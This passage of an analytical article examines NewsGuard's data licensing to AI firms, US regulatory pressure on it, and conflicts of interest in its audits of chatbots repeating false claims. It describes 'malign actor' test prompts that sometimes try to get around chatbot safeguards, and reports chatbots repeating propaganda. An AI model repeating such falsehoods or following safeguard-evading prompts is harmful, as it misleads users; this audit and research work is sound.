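Microsoft's denial in 2026 and NewsGuard's training claim in 2023 could both be true, because the denial is in the present tense. Microsoft might have trained a model on the catalogue in 2023 and stopped later. More probably, NewsGuard used "train" loosely to mean giving the chatbot access to the data. NewsGuard's later descriptions of Copilot mention only that it has access to the data and uses it in answers, and NewsGuard has used "trained" just as loosely about NewsGuard AI.

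Skibinski's statement is harder to reconcile with NewsGuard's earlier ones. FAILSafe did not exist until March 2025, so Bing Chat cannot have received NewsGuard's data through it in 2023. Taken literally, his claim about the only use of the data contradicts NewsGuard's case study. The claim would be accurate if he meant current customers, or if he regarded Microsoft's licence as one for a search engine and a browser.

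He also told the Free Beacon that "AI companies do not license our data about domestic news sites." That could have been true by June 2026, once Microsoft's contract had ended. When NewsGuard gave its 2023 account, it was trying to attract AI customers and had a reason to make Microsoft's use sound important. In 2026 Skibinski was answering a charge that the ratings were biasing AI models, so he had a reason to play down their reach.

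The line about "top AI companies" fits Skibinski's account if those companies are buying only FAILSafe, a set of data on hostile governments that is much smaller than the full set of ratings. In that case the line could easily mislead readers, because it appears beside the full ratings in a general description of NewsGuard's data.

The denials from Microsoft and Anthropic are also narrow. A company that never trains on the data could still use them to filter search results or check answers, so Anthropic's statement does not rule out that it is a FAILSafe customer, though there is no public evidence that it is one.

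Microsoft appears to be the only AI developer that has confirmed it licenses the data. The other technology companies named do different work. Moderators at GIPHY, a library of animated images, consult the catalogue, and the social media app Ethos Network showed people the catalogue's debunks before they posted, according to McCoole. SafetyKit, a content moderation platform, uses NewsGuard's data to flag misinformation on social media, the Free Beacon reported. In December 2023 McCoole mentioned confidential tests of AI models for "partners in the AI sector", but did not name them.

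A chatbot citing NewsGuard is not evidence that its developer has licensed NewsGuard's data. The Daily Wire found that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, cites NewsGuard when asked whether The Daily Wire can be trusted. Grok could have found NewsGuard's opinion of the site on a public web page.

NewsGuard is still looking for buyers. Its sales page, *Detox Your AI*, offers both databases for model training and retrieval. Skibinski said that AI companies "would be welcome to license our full dataset", which suggests that none was doing so in June 2026. NewsGuard has also competed with these companies since it launched NewsGuard AI later that month. In the launch announcement, Crovitz said that large language models "shoplift journalism from many publishers" by using it without payment.

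### Government pressure on NewsGuard's customers

A company thinking of buying the data also has to consider that senior US officials are hostile to NewsGuard. On 13 November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission and now its chairman, wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, and to other technology companies about NewsGuard. Carr questioned whether a platform that relied on NewsGuard's products would be acting in "good faith" under Section 230, the Free Beacon reported. This law protects online services from many lawsuits, including those over material they remove in good faith.

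Carr's letter told customers that using NewsGuard might carry a legal risk, though it did not change the law. He also described NewsGuard as part of a "censorship cartel" that used its partnerships with advertising agencies to censor certain outlets, according to NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026). NewsGuard answers that the First Amendment protects its ratings and that it gives people information to make their own decisions.

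On 20 May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The demand had 31 parts, covered the period since 2018, and sought documents about the ratings, the identities of customers and NewsGuard's communications with them. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to keep advertising away from certain publishers. A single advertiser's decision to avoid a website falls outside this antitrust theory because it involves no collusion.

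NewsGuard gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages of documents. In January 2026 it asked the agency to withdraw the demand, calling it retaliation for its journalism. NewsGuard argued that disclosing its customer lists would deter existing customers and potential ones, and said its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. In its later lawsuit, NewsGuard put its share of the market for these services at less than 0.1%, according to Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), an article strongly sympathetic to NewsGuard.

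The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the petition in March 2026. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, he replied that the demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 outstanding in the same investigation, that antitrust investigators often ask for customers' names, and that NewsGuard had not shown any change in what it published. FTC staff had also narrowed the request about customers to organisations that used the ratings, which would still have included any AI company that licensed them.

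NewsGuard argues that the FTC is retaliating against it, and cites Ferguson's remarks as evidence. In November 2024, before he became chairman, he wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly in violation of antitrust law. NewsGuard also noted that in August 2025 a federal judge blocked a similar demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, as probable retaliation. The FTC has appealed against that decision, and Ferguson says his remarks simply described his enforcement priorities.

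The clearest effect on customers came when the FTC let the advertising company Omnicom buy its rival IPG, on conditions that the agency tightened in September 2025 after comments from Newsmax and others. The final order restricts the merged company's use of services that judge the "veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". NewsGuard says this effectively bars Omnicom from using its ratings. Ferguson counters that the order does not name NewsGuard and applies to every organisation of its kind. Whatever the FTC's motive, NewsGuard can lose a large customer because of an order worded this way.

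On 6 February 2026 NewsGuard sued the FTC, with lawyers from the free-speech group FIRE. The FTC withdrew its demand on 16 April, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. It said a settlement with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had made the records unnecessary. The settlement stops those companies from directing advertising on similar grounds unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. The FTC also dropped its demands to Media Matters and the Global Disinformation Index at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

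NewsGuard told the court that the settlement had made things worse by restricting more of its potential customers. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused a preliminary injunction because, according to NewsGuard's lawyer, the company had not shown irreparable harm. That reason doesn't settle whether the FTC retaliated, and NewsGuard may ask for an injunction again.

NewsGuard appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the kind of harm the company had suffered. The judges do not appear to have ruled yet, so Friedrich's decision remains the latest ruling.

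The FTC's orders apply to advertising companies and do not prevent AI developers from licensing the data. No AI company has publicly said that it dropped or rejected NewsGuard because of political pressure. But the pressure gives any customer a reason to keep its name private, which makes NewsGuard's claim about "top AI companies" harder for outsiders to check.

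## Auditing AI companies while selling to them

NewsGuard regularly tests the chatbots of companies it wants as customers, and publishes how often the chatbots repeat false claims. High failure rates make its data look more necessary, so it has a financial interest in the results. There is no public evidence that NewsGuard has altered a result for commercial reasons, but its business creates four possible conflicts of interest.

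### The 2023 tests

In early 2023 NewsGuard's analysts took 100 claims from the catalogue, which then held more than 1,400, and asked chatbots to promote each one. ChatGPT-3.5 complied 80 times, ChatGPT-4 all 100 times and Google's Bard 76 times. MediaPost's *Generative AI Bots Continue Spewing False Narratives, Audit Finds* (2023) reports that the analysts repeated the test on ChatGPT-4 and Bard in August with essentially the same results. The tests measured whether a user could get propaganda out of a chatbot on request, not how often an ordinary question would get a false answer, and a model that follows instructions well may score worse.

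NewsGuard soon used the scores in a sales offer. On 21 July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including outside security testing. Four days later NewsGuard (2023) cited the scores when it announced a "Misinformation Risk Audit" for AI developers. NewsGuard would test a developer's model on samples from the catalogue and report the results confidentially. The developer could then license NewsGuard's data, and the audit's "nominal" fee would be credited towards the licence.

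### The regular audits and what they disclose

In July 2024 NewsGuard (2024) launched a monthly public audit, now called the AI False Claims Monitor. It had become quarterly by January 2026. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, the methodology page, explains that analysts choose 10 claims from the catalogue and write three prompts about each:

- An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally about the claim.
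- A "leading" prompt assumes that the claim is true and asks for more details.
- A "malign actor" prompt tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

Each chatbot gives 30 answers. Analysts classify each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution counts as misinformation. NewsGuard's "fail rate" normally combines misinformation and non-responses.

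For the first year, NewsGuard published only averages for all the chatbots. Companies could get their own scores free on request, a policy NewsGuard had already announced with a June 2024 audit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) offered the full results, with each chatbot named, to anyone working at an AI company. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* (2024) reported that NewsGuard also planned to send the monthly results to the European Commission and the US AI Safety Institute. Developers therefore had some reason to care about their scores even when the public could not see them.

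On its page about the monitor, NewsGuard openly advertises "bespoke red-teaming" for AI companies, using similar methods, and offers to license the catalogue to them. But on the methodology page, it does not disclose that it sells data to AI companies, or whether any of the companies it tests is a customer.

NewsGuard also does not routinely publish its prompts. The June 2025 *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) quotes one prompt in full and names no customers. NewsGuard says people can request prompts and examples for verification.

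The latest edition is less open than the early ones. According to the public page for NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), analysts tested 11 chatbots on 10 claims. The page names the chatbots but doesn't give the results. Readers must fill in a contact form to get the report, and by doing so they agree to receive emails from NewsGuard.

### A reason to report high failure rates

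NewsGuard sells protection against false answers, so it benefits if chatbots appear to give many of them. In March 2025 it tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. NewsGuard launched FAILSafe days later. The timing shows that the audit helped to market the product, but it doesn't show that the figure was wrong or that it was unreasonable to sell a remedy.

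NewsGuard's presentation of its August 2025 results is more questionable. NewsGuard (2025) announced that the "average fail rate doubles", because chatbots had repeated false claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. But NewsGuard's usual fail rate also counts declining to answer as a failure, and by that definition the rate had fallen from 49% to 35%. Chatbots had stopped declining to answer, so they repeated more falsehoods but also debunked more of them. NewsGuard explained this further down in the announcement but chose the more alarming number for the headline.

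The choice of months also matters, because NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) reported an unusually low share of repeated claims, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a figure far below that for August 2025.

| Edition | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
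| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between the two August editions, the share of answers that repeated a false claim nearly doubled. Between the two July editions, it fell by a third, although the second July test included one more chatbot. Each edition used only 10 claims, so a few difficult ones can change the average a lot. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) put the share at more than 28%, close to the figure for June 2025, so the series shows no steady trend.

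But NewsGuard has also published good news, and has sometimes played it down for sound reasons. In its *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), NewsGuard reported that the fail rate had dropped to about 38%, but said this was probably because several of the claims were unusually prominent and other publishers had widely debunked them.

Outside tests are a better check. In the July 2026 experiment that NPR scored using NewsGuard's narratives and fact-checks, chatbots failed about a quarter of the time. NPR also reports that the Zurich researcher Morgan Wack has audited some of the same chatbots on similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims from its own coverage, and some gave misinformation both before and after it had published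 its articles.

These results make it unlikely that NewsGuard invented the problem or greatly exaggerated it through its scoring. They are weaker evidence on whether its prompts resemble what people normally ask. Google told NPR that the experiment's questions were "rare" and unrepresentative, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Google has an interest here too, but its point about unrepresentative questions applies to any test made up entirely of false claims.

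Twenty-two public broadcasters found a much higher figure, with AI assistants misrepresenting news content 45% of the time, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). This does not settle the matter, because it measures how well the assistants report the news rather than whether they repeat known falsehoods.

### A much lower figure from academic researchers

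Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published the main academic challenge to the Pravda audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in October 2025. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern. They ran each prompt four times on each chatbot in each city, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a site in the Pravda network.

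Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report, including one about whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned the social network Truth Social. Three concerned well-known falsehoods that mainstream media had widely debunked. The other five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, such as one about the Pentagon supervising 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

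The three well-known claims produced no Pravda citations, NewsGuard's prompts produced 14, and the obscure ones produced 20. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to "data voids", topics with so little reliable information that a chatbot searching for them may find almost nothing except propaganda. They contrast data voids with "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that AI models absorb their claims in training or find them through search. If grooming had worked, they argue, Pravda sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts.

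That last step is open to doubt. Even a successful flood of propaganda might have little effect on well-covered topics and show up mainly in data voids, where reliable pages are scarce. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network does not seem to target data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whether or not Western media cover the subject. But the network could fill voids without targeting them, so the two explanations are compatible, and Brill himself has described it as filling a void. Supplying a debunk could help in either case.

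The gap between 33% and 5% is easier to explain, because the two tests differed in several ways:

- Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions, whereas NewsGuard's audits normally include leading and malicious prompts.
- They counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if it confirmed the false claim. NewsGuard's published rules also count answers that repeat a claim with a caveat.
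- They tested four chatbots, and left out Perplexity and Inflection's Pi, which had the worst scores in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit.
- They ran their test more than six weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, when the chatbots may have had new debunks to draw on.

Both figures could be accurate for what they measure. The lower one is probably closer to the risk for someone who asks a neutral question about Russian propaganda. However, Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary, and 13 prompts cannot represent all such questions. NewsGuard's figure is better understood as a stress-test result. Readers who see only that chatbots repeated propaganda "a third of the time" could easily mistake that for the rate in everyday use.

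Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for not separating claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation. The complaint about missing prompts is sound. NewsGuard's current rules only partly support the complaint about flagged claims, because they count an answer that labels a claim as misinformation as a debunk. Alyukov and colleagues do not accuse NewsGuard of a conflict of interest.

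NewsGuard's published answer to such challenges is general and probably predates the study. In its FAQ, NewsGuard attributes different results in later tests to new debunks, updates to the chatbots, and differences in users' location and subscription. It says it has given researchers newer claims and prompts so they can check the weaknesses themselves. It also defends its leading and malicious prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some users have an agenda.

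This is a reasonable defence of the prompts, but an average over all three kinds hides the differences between them. Publishing a separate score for neutral questions would show how much of the failure rate depends on users who want a false answer. The point about timing is fair too, but it also means that NewsGuard's results are hard to check afterwards. Outsiders would need the prompts and the chatbots' complete answers from the day of the test.

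### A reason to spare customers

NewsGuard has an opposite incentive too, since a developer might not buy from a company that had just embarrassed it in public. Withholding individual scores reduced that risk. In its FAQ, NewsGuard explains the policy by saying that the weaknesses affect the whole industry and that singling out one company would distract from them. But when it first published the scores by name, in September 2025, Skibinski said it had kept them anonymous "to encourage collaboration with the platforms".

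Collaboration could simply mean helping companies fix their chatbots, but it could also lead to a sale, especially when the offer of free scores appears beside a sales contact. The policy does not seem to have persuaded the companies. NewsGuard asked all ten for comment on the September report and none replied, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

Microsoft is the only known customer whose audit scores can be checked for favouritism. Its contract with NewsGuard may still have been running in August 2025. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reproduces most of that month's scores, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok credibility study shows Google misleads less* gives the scores for Grok and You.com.

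| Chatbot | Answers that repeated a false claim, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 10% |
| Gemini | 17% |
| Grok and You.com | 33% |
| Copilot and Le Chat | 37% |
| ChatGPT and Meta AI | 40% |
| Perplexity | 47% |
| Pi | 57% |

Microsoft's Copilot did slightly worse than the average of 35%, so its score shows no obvious sign of special treatment. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard also named Copilot among six chatbots that had repeated a fabricated quotation attributed to Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament.

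But Copilot's score cannot settle the question. Copilot gave 11 false answers out of 30, and one more would have put it level with ChatGPT. Even if all 30 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate would run from about 20% to 56%. NewsGuard said that a year of audits had made its data on each company "robust enough" to publish, but every score in the table matches a whole number of answers out of 30, which suggests that each comes from a single month.

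There is also no way to tell what Copilot would have scored without the licence. Using NewsGuard's data might have improved its answers, so an excellent score would not have proved that NewsGuard marked it leniently. An average score does not rule out leniency either, because generous marking could have raised a bad score to average. Outsiders could test for leniency by marking the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them, but they would need the full set of answers.

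The July 2023 announcement raises a similar doubt. In it, NewsGuard published failure rates for ChatGPT and Bard but, without explanation, none for Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot), even though Bing Chat was the one with access to NewsGuard's data. NewsGuard did criticise Copilot by name in a 2026 audit, for citing a fake news site about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, but by then Microsoft had said publicly that it had not renewed the contract.

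### Test questions from the product on sale

NewsGuard draws its test questions from the catalogue it sells. A developer that licensed the catalogue would receive debunks of the same claims, so its chatbot could score better on the test without getting better at judging new rumours.

The most widely repeated claim in the June 2025 audit was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Social media users had based it on a misreading of flight-tracking data. NewsGuard asked the chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, and six of the 11 repeated it as fact. Talbot and Olson note that two generally reliable outlets had also published it: *The Telegraph*, which NewsGuard rates at 75, and the Australian site News.com.au, which it rates at 100. Filtering out low-rated sources would therefore not have removed the error, but the catalogue's debunk could have corrected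 it.

A user who asked about that plane would have benefited from the better answer. The catalogue is meant to cover the most significant falsehoods in circulation, so improvement on those claims has some value. NewsGuard also chooses claims that are spreading at the time of each audit, so a developer cannot prepare by memorising old ones.

Using the catalogue also makes it harder to assess NewsGuard's claim that its red-teaming cuts failures by two-thirds or more. If the analysts measured the improvement with claims from the catalogue, it could be limited to those claims. A fairer test would use false claims chosen by another organisation.

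Nothing in Copilot's record suggests that buying the data led to a high score. Its result in August 2025 was middling, and in the study by Alyukov and colleagues it gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites. Those 28 were about 27% of Copilot's answers in the study. It seldom endorsed the false claims, but a chatbot that used NewsGuard's source data to filter its search results should have cited fewer of those sites. Microsoft's licence may have lapsed by then, or Copilot may not have used the data to filter results.

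These citations also seem to conflict with The Decoder's account of NewsGuard's findings. According to that account, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and turned to the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. But when Alyukov and colleagues collected their answers in late April, at least eight of Copilot's answers to NewsGuard's own prompts still cited Pravda sites.

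### Competing with the chatbots it tests

Since launching NewsGuard AI in June 2026, NewsGuard has also competed with the companies it audits. A poor audit result for ChatGPT or Gemini could now help NewsGuard win subscribers directly. Crovitz told CNN that leading models' susceptibility to foreign disinformation was one reason "we saw an opening in the market", Stelter reported.

The audits began two years before NewsGuard AI launched, so NewsGuard did not create them to promote its chatbot. It has continued to publish them since. In August 2026, NewsGuard reported that seven Chinese chatbots had failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). It also tested ten leading Western chatbots on the same claims.

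NewsGuard's work with NPR in July 2026 is some evidence that competition has not come to control its research. Weeks after launching a rival product, it helped with an experiment after which NPR wrote in its headline that AI chatbots "did surprisingly well". NPR controlled the scoring and the article, so NewsGuard could not choose that conclusion, but it had agreed to a test that might lead to it. The article describes NewsGuard as a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sources, but does not mention that it also sells its own chatbot.
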